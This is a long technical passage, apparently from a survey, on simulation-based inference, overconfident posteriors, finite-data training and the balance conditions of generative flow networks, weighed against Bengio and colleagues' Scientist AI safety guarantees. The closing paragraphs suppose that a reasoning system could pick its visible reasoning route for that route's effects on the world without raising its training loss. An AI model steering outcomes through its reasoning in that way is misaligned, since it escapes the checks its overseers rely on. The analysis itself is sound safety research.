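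A network can pass without being accurate. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, and Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, point out that a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes perfectly. With the two coins, this network always answers one half. The failure shows up in its log loss, which is 0.693 nats against 0.597.

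Laplante and colleagues ran the check on neural posterior estimation in four standard test problems, with five training set sizes. The networks were overconfident on two of them, an artificial problem known as SLCP and a predator-prey model. The overconfidence was stronger with few simulations but persisted with more. On the other two, average coverage was close to correct, although individual training runs sometimes varied a lot. The networks were also severely overconfident on a cosmology problem with only 900 simulated universes for training.

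In these experiments, as in Feder and Urbanke's, the posterior minimizes the loss. But Feder and Urbanke could generate new sequences for every training step, whereas a slow simulator forces researchers to reuse a fixed set of examples. A network can then lower its training loss by concentrating probability around the values of θ in that set. Early stopping is a common safeguard against this, but Laplante and colleagues switched it off to isolate the effect of the objective, so their main results may overstate the problem for users who keep it on.

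Estimates can also be underconfident, as they were for all the parameters in *First Estimation of Model Parameters for Neutrino-Induced Nucleon Knockout Using Simulation-Based Inference* (March 2026), an analysis of how neutrinos knock particles out of atomic nuclei. Scientists usually prefer underconfidence to overconfidence, since an overconfident posterior can rule out the true value.

Hermans and colleagues first drew wide attention to overconfidence. They tested neural posterior estimation and several other methods on seven problems, from queues to gravitational waves, using between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, and a large number of simulations did not always prevent it. Methods that narrow their simulations round by round tended to do worse. Hermans and colleagues suggest that if one round wrongly excludes some values of θ, later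 rounds stop simulating them, which reinforces the mistake. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, though not always enough.

Coverage is an average over simulated datasets, so a network can pass the check and still give a poor posterior for the one real dataset a scientist cares about. Hermans and colleagues also assumed that the simulator describes the real process correctly, which the check cannot test because all its test cases come from the simulator.

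## Which answers are still fixed when the training data are finite?

The proof that log loss has its minimum at the posterior concerns an average over every example the simulation could produce. A training run only ever draws some of them. The population risk of a predictor is its expected loss over everything the simulation could produce:

L(q) = E[−ln q(θ | x)].

The empirical risk is its average loss over the m examples actually drawn:

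L̂(q) = (1/m) Σ −ln q(θ_j | x_j), summing over j = 1 to m.

The posterior is the unique minimizer of the expected loss under the true distribution. The average loss over a finite training set has a different minimizer, because it replaces the true distribution with the drawn examples.

In the two-coin simulation, suppose a small training set contains five cases of two heads. The chance that the coin is the biased one in all five is 0.719⁵, or about 0.19. If that happens, and the predictor gives the biased coin probability q after two heads, the total loss on the five examples is −5 ln q, which is lowest at q = 1. The posterior is 0.719, and a predictor that answers 1 has infinite population risk because two heads come from the fair coin 28% of the time. Even with a different mix of coins, the best empirical answer for five examples is a multiple of 0.2, so it can't equal the posterior.

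A predictor that can give any answer to any input minimizes the empirical risk by reporting the frequencies in its training set. After k occurrences of two heads, the reported frequency typically differs from the posterior by about 0.45/√k. This difference is 0.20 for five occurrences and 0.007 for 4,450, the number expected in 10,000 simulations.

Most simulators produce such varied data that no input occurs twice. The hypothesis behind each training input then has an observed frequency of 1, so the empirical minimizer gives it probability 1. For any other input, the empirical risk doesn't depend on the answer. Real networks usually do better, because they tend to give similar answers to similar inputs and because training often stops early. Minimizing the empirical risk does not guarantee this improvement.

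### Three targets

"Data" here can mean the simulated examples the network trains on or the real observations we want to reason about. Having too few simulated examples causes the errors above. When there are few real observations, the posterior stays spread over several hypotheses, and a good predictor should report exactly that uncertainty.

Suppose someone picks one of the two coins at random and flips it. The coin happens to be the fair one, but nobody knows this. There are three candidates for the probability that the next flip is heads:

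| Real data | True distribution, P* | Posterior predictive, P_n | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 flips, 2 heads | 0.5 | 0.716 | 1 |
| 20 flips, 11 heads | 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.55 |

The middle column shows the target of training on simulations. More computing power can bring the predictor closer to P_n, but moving P_n closer to P* requires more real data.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1 if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the theories form a list of distinct distributions, and the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival by the KL divergence between them. For the fair coin against the biased one, this is 0.223 nats per flip, so it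 takes about 21 flips to get from even odds to 100 to 1.

Convergence can fail if the observations are not independent draws of this kind. For example, if two theories disagree only about the first observation, later observations cannot distinguish them.

The true theory may also be missing from the list. The posterior then concentrates on whichever theories have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, proves a similar result for the posterior predictive. Suppose the real coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the only theories on the list are still 50% and 80%. Their divergences are 0.020 and 0.105 nats, so the posterior probability that the coin is fair approaches 1, and the prediction settles at 0.5. The observed frequency settles at the correct 0.6. The Bayesian answer is unique at every stage, but its error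 approaches 0.1 as the data grow.

### Fresh simulations

Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time to estimate how small changes in the weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The source of the examples determines which average loss this process tends to reduce.

Let z be the log odds of the network's answer q after two heads. For a single example, the slope of the log loss with respect to z is q − 1 if the coin was biased and q if it was fair. Averaged over the simulation, the slope is

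0.719 × (q − 1) + 0.281 × q = q − 0.719,

which is zero only at the posterior. Over the five unlucky examples, the average slope is q − 1. This is negative for every q below 1, so repeated passes over those five examples keep pushing the answer towards 1.

A fresh example therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of the population risk, even though nobody can compute that risk. The steps are noisy, so q keeps moving around 0.719 unless they shrink over time. The estimate is unbiased because the current weights do not depend on the new example. On a second pass over the same examples, the weights do depend on them, and training then reduces the empirical risk instead.

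For much the same reason, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, treat large language models that pass over their training text once as minimizing population risk. The population is text, so the model that minimizes this risk reproduces the distribution of what people write. To learn a posterior over facts, a model needs examples from a simulation or an objective that scores its answers against the prior and the likelihood.

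### Does generalization become a matter of computing power?

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded from this that "scaling is only limited by computation, not by data", because a Scientist AI would train on synthetic examples. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that aiming at P_n turns the classical problem of generalizing from training to deployment into an optimization problem.

This is true of the error caused by reusing a fixed set of examples, which Feder and Urbanke avoided by generating new sequences at every step. But the gap between P_n and P* remains. The 2026 safety theorem measures the probability of harm using P_n, so a predictor that matches P_n counts as correct under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not establish whether a finite dataset contains enough information for P_n to recognise the relevant hazards.

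Their 2025 paper argues that the amount of real data needed may be modest, since describing how a world works takes less information than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page. Strong play requires a large network, but that network can learn from games it generates using the rules. However, the programmers of Go systems already knew the rules. A Scientist AI would have to infer its theories from real data, and any mistakes in those theories would carry over into its synthetic examples.

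The network also has to generalize in the ordinary sense, because any training run draws a finite number of examples and the network answers every other query by extrapolating from them. Bengio and colleagues describe generalization as correctly guessing where probable theories lie in regions that training has not visited. Fresh examples make extrapolation errors count towards the risk that training reduces, so further computation can shrink these errors. But the network must still extrapolate after any finite amount of computation.

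### What the convergence theorems prove

Nagler separates two sources of error in prior-data fitted networks. The first is that the network usually can't represent the exact posterior predictive, even with the best possible weights. The second comes from training on a finite number of simulated datasets. With m datasets, the weights that minimize the empirical risk differ from the best weights by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so using four times as many datasets halves the second error but leaves the first unchanged.

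The theorem assumes a fixed number of weights and a loss that curves upwards in every direction around the best weights. Many networks violate the second condition. In the small adding network described earlier, p and r could change together without affecting any sum, so the loss was flat in that direction. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum of the empirical risk. Nagler points out that large networks of this type usually train in a single pass and never reach that minimum.

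Błasiok and colleagues ask what a low loss implies for a predictor that is still far from the best one. They consider calibration, which requires, for example, that the event happen in 80% of the cases given an answer of 0.8. If it happens in only 70% of them, changing every 0.8 to 0.7 would lower the expected loss under any strictly proper rule. If it happens in 80%, no replacement for 0.8 can lower the expected loss. A predictor is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its answers reduces its expected loss.

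They also prove an approximate version, which allows only smooth relabellings, where the correction changes no faster than the answer does. Let g be the largest reduction in expected Brier loss that such a relabelling can achieve. Let c be the smooth calibration error, a measure that is zero only under perfect calibration. Then

c² ≤ g ≤ 2c.

For example, if no smooth relabelling can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar pair of inequalities holds for log loss when the relabelling is applied to the log odds.

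Minimizing a proper loss thus produces calibration if the family of predictors includes smoothly relabelled versions of its own members. A deep network can often represent a relabelling with a few extra layers, but logistic regression can't, because it fits a single S-shaped curve. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, two classes are equally common, and a number x is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the first class and between −1 and 3 for the second. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. Just below x = 1, the best logistic curve gives about 0.8 instead of 0.5. Logistic regression can also give a constant answer of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss.

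These results concern population risk. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated because they fitted small datasets almost perfectly. A simple relabelling could still improve their loss on new images, even though none could improve it on the training images.

Calibration is a much weaker property than matching the posterior. For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues need the answers to individual queries to converge. They assume, without proof, that the share of deployment queries on which Q differs from P_n by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero as training continues.

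This implies a property called epistemic caution. With a tolerance of 0.1, a failure is a query where the predictor puts the probability of harm below 0.05 although the posterior puts it above 0.1, or makes the equivalent mistake near probability 1. Every failure involves an error of more than 0.05. Such errors become rare under the assumption, so failures do too.

Under the uniqueness requirement, the answer to each query in the family approaches the posterior if the loss goes to zero. The requirement doesn't show that training will drive the loss to zero, or give a point in training by which all the answers must be close to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues note that after any finite amount of training, there may be rare queries on which the predictor is overconfident.

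### Queries with no weight in training

Some answers stay free even at the exact minimum of the population risk. The 2026 objective is a weighted average of losses on individual queries,

J(Q) = Σ π(x, y) J_(x,y)(Q),

where π(x, y) is the probability that training selects the query. If that probability is zero, the answer doesn't affect J. The posterior for the query may be perfectly well defined, but the objective gives no reason to report it.

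For example, the first version of TabPFN, the network for tabular data, was trained on datasets with 1 to 1,023 rows, although it accepts larger ones. Nagler argues that there is no reason to expect its answers on larger datasets to match the posterior for any prior. Its predictions do improve with more rows, but he attributes this mainly to the way transformers average over their inputs, which they do whatever their trained weights are.

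For J to have a unique minimizer, every query in the family must have a weight above zero. This is possible even for an infinite list of queries, with weights such as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, but most of the weights are then tiny. Suppose the loss on each query is the KL divergence from the posterior's answer to the predictor's, and J has fallen to ε. The divergence on a query with weight w is then at most ε/w, so by Pinsker's inequality the error in the probability is at most √(ε/(2w)). With ε = 0.001, the error is at most about 0.07 for a query with a weight of 0.1, and about 0.22 for one with a weight of 0.01. For a weight of 0.0001 the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the error.

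Bengio and colleagues therefore require safety-relevant queries to receive at least a share τ_s of the training weight. These are the guardrail's questions about harm, including every query where releasing the answer could change the probability of the harmful event.

The minimum applies to these queries as a group. If τ_s is 0.1 and J is 0.001, the average divergence over the safety queries is at most 0.01 nats, so at most one in eight of them, counted by weight, can have an error of 0.2 or more. The minimum does not limit the error on any particular query. If a million safety queries share the 0.1 equally, each has a weight of one ten-millionth, and a few of them could be badly wrong with almost no effect on J.

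The formal definitions also have a gap. The guardrail's questions are about interventions, such as how likely harm is if the system releases a certain answer, but Bengio and colleagues point out that their query language does not yet include interventions. They outline how to add them and leave the details for later work. Until then, the uniqueness requirement does not formally cover the safety queries, although it is meant to.

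### Conditions with probability zero

More training weight can't help when a query has no posterior answer. A conditional probability is a ratio,

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x),

and if x is impossible, both the numerator and the denominator are zero. Multiplying out gives P(x and y) = P(y | x) × P(x), which becomes 0 = P(y | x) × 0. Every number between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation. A query that starts "given that the coin is both fair and biased" has this problem.

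A condition can also be possible on its own but contradict the data. If the dataset records that the lawn was wet on Monday, "given that the lawn was dry on Monday" has probability zero under P_n. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that the posterior answer is unique whenever x and the dataset have positive joint probability under the prior. Even without a condition, the posterior over theories is undefined if every theory gives the observations probability zero, as Bengio and colleagues noted in 2024.

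In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat this freedom as a safety problem and propose to exclude inconsistent questions. This is hard, partly because their remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts relies on hypothetical worlds in which the AI has no influence or doesn't exist. If the dataset mentions the AI, a world without it may contradict the data. For such cases, they suggest that a second copy of the system estimate whether showing the first copy's answer to people would cause harm. This limits the harm an arbitrary answer can do, but the answer is still arbitrary because the second copy doesn't change it.

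Treating a published forecast as an intervention, as the 2026 paper does, avoids some of these contradictions. In a causal model, one can set the forecast to any value and compute the consequences, even if the system would never have announced that value. This helps only with the variable being set, so the rest of the condition must still be consistent with the data.

When a condition is very unlikely but possible, the correct answer is unique, but small errors can change a system's estimate of it a lot. Suppose P(x) is one in a million and P(x and y) is 0.2 in a million, so the correct probability of y given x is 0.2. If a system estimates the two probabilities separately and overestimates only the second, by one in ten million, its answer is 0.3.

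The uniqueness requirement of 2026 makes sense only if the family of queries contains no impossible conditions, or if the designers fix the answers to such queries by convention. Code around the predictor could also reject these queries, but it would first have to detect them. Bengio and colleagues expect each condition to be a list of requirements, each offering one or more alternatives. Deciding whether such a list can be satisfied is the standard example of an NP-complete problem and is very hard in the worst case. If the check misses a contradiction, the objective places no constraint on the predictor's answer to that query.

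## What do the balance conditions of generative flow networks fix, and what do they leave free?

Training on simulated examples requires a simulator that can keep producing hypotheses together with matching data. In many scientific problems, there is instead one dataset, and a computer can multiply the prior by the likelihood for any hypothesis. The obstacle to computing the posterior is the normalizing constant, the sum of these products over all hypotheses.

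Suppose biologists want to know which proteins in a cell influence which others. Each hypothesis is a graph, a set of arrows between proteins that form no loops. Five proteins allow 29,281 such graphs, and ten allow about 4 × 10^18. A computer can score one graph quickly, but it can't score them all, and without the sum of all the scores it can't draw graphs from the posterior directly.

The standard remedy, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), moves between graphs by adding or removing one arrow at a time. It accepts or rejects each step so that, in the long run, it visits graphs in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If only improbable graphs lie between two groups of probable ones, it can take a very long time to get from one group to the other.

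A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds each graph from scratch, one arrow at a time. Training adjusts the probability of each addition until finished graphs appear in proportion to their scores. Bengio, in *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, points out that if the score is the prior times the likelihood, the finished graphs are samples from the posterior.

### States, flows and policies

A partly built object is a state, and adding a piece is an action. Every path begins at the same empty state and ends at a finished object x. Actions only add pieces, so a path never returns to an earlier state. Each finished object has a positive score R(x), called its reward.

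The name "flow" comes from an analogy with water in pipes. An amount Z enters at the empty state, splits and merges on the way, and leaves at the finished objects. F(s) is the flow through state s, and F(s→s′) is the flow along the action from s to s′. Two sets of probabilities follow from these amounts:

- The forward policy P_F(s′ | s) = F(s→s′) / F(s) is the share of the water in s that goes on to s′. The network uses it to build objects.
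- The backward policy P_B(s | s′) = F(s→s′) / F(s′) is the share of the water in s′ that came from s.

In a small example, a network can build two finished objects, x with reward 3 and y with reward 1. These rewards have the same ratio as the products for the wet lawn, 0.225 and 0.075, so the posterior is again 0.75 and 0.25. The first action leads to state u or state v. From u the network can finish either x or y, but from v only x.

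Let b be the fraction of x's flow that passes through u. Then u carries a flow of 3b to x and 1 to y, while v carries 3(1 − b) to x. The total flow is 4, so the first step goes to u with probability (3b + 1)/4.

| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow through u | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Flow through v | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Probability that the first step goes to u | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| Probability of x from u | 0.6 | 0.375 |
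| Probability of ending at x | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last row is the same for every b because the two routes to x contribute 3b/4 and 3(1 − b)/4, which sum to 3/4.

### Three ways to write the balance

Training has to find such a flow without knowing Z. Researchers use three main conditions for this, and the loss for each is the squared log-ratio of its two sides.

**Flow matching** requires that as much water leaves each intermediate state as enters it, and that the inflow at each finished object equals its reward:

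Σ F(s→s′), over all s that lead to s′ = Σ F(s′→s″), over all s″ that s′ leads to.

These are linear equations, and *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) notes that they generally don't have a unique solution. The example has five unknown flows, one for each action, but only four equations, one each for u, v, x and y, so b remains free.

**Detailed balance** applies to a single action. The flow that the forward policy sends along it must equal the flow that the backward policy traces back:

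F(s) P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) P_B(s | s′), with F(x) = R(x) at finished objects.

**Trajectory balance** applies to a whole path from the empty state to x:

Z × P_F(path) = R(x) × P_B(path | x),

where P_F(path) is the product of the forward probabilities along the path and P_B(path | x) is the product of the backward ones. With b = 0.5, the path through u to x gives 4 × 0.625 × 0.6 = 1.5 on the left and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 on the right.

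*Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the third condition because the other two spread reward information slowly. If the network samples an object with an unexpectedly high reward, flow matching and detailed balance first correct the last step, then the one before it, and so on over many updates. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), which proposed detailed balance, had already described this problem. Trajectory balance corrects every step of a path at once, although its updates can be noisier. It also includes the reward directly, which *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives as the reason for its popularity.

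### Why trajectory balance gives the right probabilities

Suppose the condition holds on every path. Take any finished object x and add up both sides over all the paths that end there:

Z × Σ P_F(path) = R(x) × Σ P_B(path | x).

The sum on the left is P(x), the probability that the forward policy ends at x. The sum on the right is 1. A walk that starts at x and follows the backward policy must eventually arrive at the empty state, since every other state has a predecessor and no state comes up twice. The walk takes exactly one of the paths, so their probabilities add up to 1. Therefore

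Z × P(x) = R(x).

Summing Z P(x) = R(x) over all finished objects x gives Z = Σ R(x), because the probabilities P(x) sum to 1. So P(x) is R(x) divided by the total reward.

If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, Z is the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule. Training treats Z as one more adjustable number instead of summing the rewards to compute it, and the loss can be zero on every path only if Z is correct.

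A solution always exists if the number of states is finite. Any backward policy that gives every possible predecessor a positive probability determines one. Each finished object x starts with flow R(x), and the backward policy divides the flow through each state among its predecessors, back to the initial state. This gives the flow along every action, and dividing that flow by the total flow through the state the action leaves gives the forward policy.

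For a given backward policy, only one forward policy satisfies the balance condition. The condition fixes the probability of each path at R(x) P_B(path | x) / Z, and these path probabilities determine the probability of each step.

### The freedom in the route

The balance conditions thus fix how often each object appears, but the probability of each route to it depends on the backward policy. A graph with k arrows has k! routes, one for each order in which the arrows could be added, so a graph with ten arrows has 3,628,800. A backward policy that removes a random arrow at each step makes all the orders equally likely. One that is much more likely to remove arrows in alphabetical order makes one route far more common than the others, but the posterior over finished graphs stays the same.

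Many implementations train the backward policy along with the forward one, so the route depends on the training run. In one experiment, Whitammer and colleagues trained networks to reach points on a grid by moving right or up. With a fixed uniform backward policy, the forward probabilities varied across the grid in a complicated pattern, but when the backward policy was trained too, the network tended to make all its moves in one direction before starting on the other. They suggest that a neural network can represent this simpler pattern more precisely. On a large grid, training both policies was also much faster than training only the forward one, perhaps because the network could approach any one of many solutions.

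The two-route example shows how this freedom can help a limited network. Suppose a network can only choose its first step with equal probabilities. If b is fixed at 0.5, zero loss requires the first step to go to u with probability 0.625, which this network can't do. If training can also adjust b, it can reach zero loss at b = 1/3, where the first step goes to u with probability 0.5. Half of the paths through u then end at x, and x has probability 0.75 as required.

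Designers can also choose which routes to favor. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) describes a method that first trains the backward policy to prefer routes through pieces that many high-reward objects share. The method then freezes the backward policy and trains the forward policy, which now has a unique optimum.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires zero loss on every path. A training run only measures the loss on the paths it samples, so the training policy, which is the distribution these paths are drawn from, must give every path positive probability. Otherwise, the measured loss can be zero even though the network is wrong about an entire region.

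In practice, a positive probability may not be enough. We can add a third object to the example, with reward 96, which the network can reach only through another state w. The total reward is now 100, so the network should sample the new object 96% of the time. Suppose the network has learned Z = 4 and the right proportions of x and y, but goes to w only once in a million attempts.

On the paths to x and y, the loss is almost zero. On the path through w, it is the square of ln(4 × 0.000001 / 96), or about 289. If the training paths come from the network's own forward policy, the average loss is 289 divided by a million, or about 0.0003. There is a 99% chance that 10,000 training paths will all miss the third object. The measured loss will then be practically zero, even though the network has missed a hypothesis with 96% of the posterior probability.

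Random exploration makes such errors easier to detect. If the training policy picks the first step at random one time in a hundred, it goes to w about once in 300 paths, and the average loss rises to nearly 1. In a real problem, however, reaching the missing object may take twenty specific steps, which random exploration is unlikely to find. Bengio notes that a GFlowNet avoids MCMC's difficulty of moving between separate groups of good hypotheses, but needs an exploratory training policy to discover them.

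Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, quantify the role of coverage. Let P be the distribution of the network's finished objects and P* the correct one. For trajectory balance, their theorem gives

KL(P‖P*) + KL(P*‖P) ≤ c √(2ML).

L is half the average squared log ratio. M measures coverage and is large if training rarely samples the paths on which the forward and backward policies differ. The constant c is at most 2.

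For the network that misses the third object, M is about 500,000, and the bound is 23 nats even though L is only 0.00014. The actual value is about 16 nats. With M = 4, a loss of 0.0001 would guarantee a value below 0.06 nats. But M depends on where the network is wrong, which nobody knows during training.

The network must also be able to represent a solution. Hu and colleagues show that a limited network can reach a point where the loss gradient is zero but an imbalance remains, because no small change to the weights would reduce the imbalance. This can't happen if each flow or policy probability has its own adjustable parameter.

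The rewards must also be exact, and unbiased estimates of the likelihood are not sufficient. If a program can only estimate a likelihood and its estimate varies between calls, the network learns the average of the logarithm of the reward, according to *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (2023). Suppose the program returns 1 or 5 for object x with equal probability. The average is 3, which is correct, but the average logarithm corresponds to a reward of √5, or about 2.24. If the rewards of all other objects total 1, the network would produce x with probability 0.69 instead of 0.75.

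### Graphs with loops

Some newer systems can undo or revise earlier steps, such as language models that write words in any order and later change some of them (Brunswic, 2026, *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows*). Paths in these systems can contain loops, and the balance conditions also leave the amount of flow around a loop free. Adding flow that circulates around a loop doesn't change the distribution of final outputs, although the network may take longer to finish.

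Circulation can also shrink losses that compare inflow and outflow by their ratio, without correcting the error. If 3 units enter a state and 1 leaves, the squared log ratio is 1.21. If another 1,000 units circulate through the state, the ratio is 1,003 to 1,001, and the loss falls to 0.000004 although the imbalance is still 2 units. Brunswic proves that, for a broad class of flow-matching losses of this type, a small loss gives no guarantee of accuracy if the graph contains a loop. A small loss does give a guarantee when the loss is based on the difference between inflow and outflow.

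On a finite graph with loops, a fixed backward policy still determines a single balanced flow, a result that Brunswic credits to work from 2025. The backward policy also affects how fast training converges near the solution. Gradient descent spreads corrections along the backward policy, so a policy that takes a long time to move between parts of the graph can make training slow. In this sense, slow mixing is still a problem for GFlowNets, as it is for MCMC, but during training instead of sampling. Brunswic checked all the theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

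### Variational inference

Variational inference, an older way to approximate a posterior, chooses a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and looks for the member with the smallest divergence from the posterior. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proved that trajectory balance is closely related to this method.

To see the connection, write the loss on a path as δ², where

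δ = ln Z + ln P_F(path) − ln R(x) − ln P_B(path | x).

The slope of δ² with respect to the forward policy's weights is 2δ times the slope of ln P_F(path). In on-policy training, the paths come from the forward policy itself, so the slope of ln P_F(path) averages to zero because the probabilities of all paths always add up to 1. The constant ln Z therefore has no effect on the average slope of δ², which is exactly twice the slope of KL(P_F‖P_B), the divergence from the forward policy's distribution over paths to the correct one. This is the reverse KL divergence, which variational inference often minimizes.

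The two methods differ in off-policy training, where the paths come from a distribution other than the forward policy's. Variational inference must then reweight each path by how likely it is under the forward policy, and a few large weights can make the updates very noisy. Trajectory balance needs no weights because an exact solution has zero loss on every path, so it remains a minimizer no matter which paths are used for training. In neural posterior estimation, by contrast, drawing hypotheses from a different distribution moved the minimum. A GFlowNet's reward includes the prior, so the training policy only determines how often each path is used. If the network can't represent an exact solution, however, the training policy also affects which errors remain.

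*On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) later extended the analysis beyond discrete objects and studied when training directly on such divergences works well.

### Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy to maximize total reward. An entropy-regularized version adds a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. With a bonus of the right size, the optimal policy takes each path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward.

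If the only reward is ln R(x) at the end of a path, every path to x has weight R(x). In the two-route example, x has two paths with weight 3 and y has one with weight 1, so x appears with probability 6/7, or 0.86, instead of 0.75. Objects with more paths appear too often. If graphs are built one arrow at a time, a graph with ten arrows would be overrepresented by a factor of 3,628,800 relative to an empty one.

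Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that GFlowNets and entropy-regularized RL agree in general if each step from s to s′ earns an additional reward of ln P_B(s | s′), which is zero or negative. Researchers had at first believed that the two approaches agreed only if each object had a single route. With this correction and b = 0.5, the two paths to x each have weight 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, for a total of 3. The optimal policy is exactly the GFlowNet's forward policy for that choice of b.

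Tiapkin and colleagues also found a simple formula for the value of any policy, meaning its expected total reward including the entropy bonus:

value = ln Z − KL(P_F‖P_B).

The highest possible value is ln Z, and any shortfall equals the divergence from the correct distribution over paths. The network that missed the third object has a value of ln 4 instead of the optimal ln 100. Someone who didn't know the true total reward couldn't tell from the value alone that anything was missing.

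Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, generalized the correction to rewards that arrive during construction and proved that a version of trajectory balance for parts of a path is equivalent to path consistency learning, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. In Tiapkin and colleagues' tests on grids, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the corrected rewards converged faster than trajectory balance and detailed balance.

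Training a system with reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its optimum differs from the posterior. Whether it does depends on the rewards and the size of the entropy bonus, since a different bonus can bias the samples or make the system sample in proportion to a power of the reward.

### Comparisons with exact posteriors

Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, applied a GFlowNet to the graph problem described above. The reward was the prior probability of a graph times the probability of the data given that graph. With five variables, they could score all 29,281 graphs and compute the exact posterior. They generated 100 observations from each of 20 random graphs. For each dataset, they compared the exact posterior probability of each possible arrow with its frequency in the network's samples. The two were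 strongly correlated, as were the exact and sampled probabilities of longer connections between variables.

The 2022 study of variational inference used the same kind of problem to compare training methods, all with a fixed uniform backward policy. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's distribution and the exact posterior. This divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

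| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Detailed balance (modified) | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

With the backward policy fixed, all five methods have the same ideal solution, but their results for five variables differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The two on-policy methods did about equally well, as the theory predicts. Off-policy trajectory balance was about 500 times closer to the posterior than the on-policy version, which suggests that most of the difference came from exploration. Whitammer and colleagues attribute the poor results of off-policy variational inference to its noisy weights.

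These problems are tiny by the standards of modern machine learning, and accuracy is harder to check on larger ones. Deleu and colleagues also used 5,400 measurements of proteins in human immune cells, some taken after researchers had disturbed particular proteins. For this dataset, earlier work had computed the exact posterior probability of each arrow, but not of whole graphs.

Deleu and colleagues measured how well the arrow probabilities distinguished arrows that appear in a graph biologists broadly accept from arrows that don't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and an MCMC method 0.665. A perfect approximation would have matched the exact posterior's score, so the GFlowNet missed part of what the posterior contained. Deleu and colleagues report that their method has particular limitations with large datasets.

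Later networks infer the strengths of the connections as well as the graph. *A theory of continuous generative flow networks* (2023) compared samples from these networks with the exact posterior and found that the sampled strengths were more probable under it than those from variational methods. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a sampler that always returned the most probable value would do even better on this measure. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters with a Single* (2023) compared estimated arrow probabilities with the exact ones on 20 datasets, again with five variables.

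GFlowNets remain in use for this purpose. *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) describes them as often much faster than MCMC at exploring the posterior, because a trained network can produce new samples with little compute.

### When the route is a chain of reasoning

For a graph of proteins, the order in which the arrows were added has no scientific meaning, so leaving that order free does no harm. A language model that reasons before it answers also reaches its result through a series of steps, but people may read those steps.

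Whether the balance conditions fix the reasoning depends on what counts as the finished object. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) treat the chain of reasoning as the finished object. For a given question and answer, a chain's reward is the joint probability that a language model assigns to the question, chain and answer, so the target is the posterior over chains connecting the question to the answer. A model that writes from left to right can produce each text in only one way, so the backward policy is trivial and the balance conditions leave no freedom in the route to each chain.

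They first tested the approach on a task with a known answer. A language model with 6 billion parameters had to produce random whole numbers with equal probability, and training reduced the KL divergence from 3.37 to about 0.0001. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over reasoning chains, so they measured how useful the chains were. For example, on classifying sentences as subjective or objective with only ten labelled examples, accuracy was 10.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Such gains don't measure how closely the distribution of chains matches the posterior. The posterior also depends on the language model that supplies the probabilities, so if that model assigns a high probability to a bad argument, a perfect sampler will often produce it. *Proof Flow* (2024) extends the method to formal mathematical proofs.

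Suppose instead that the finished object is only the answer, and that u and v are two arguments for the conclusion x. The balance conditions require the system to conclude x 75% of the time. It reaches x by argument u in 37.5% of all cases if b = 0.5, and in 15% if b = 0.2. Both systems have zero loss, although their readers would get different impressions of why x is likely.

This matters for the safety argument of Bengio and colleagues, which relies on the fact that any deviation from a system's one best answer increases its training loss. If people also see the reasoning, or if some of its steps run programs or send messages, the system can also affect the world through the route it takes to the answer. As long as training can adjust the backward policy, choosing a route for its effects need not increase the loss.

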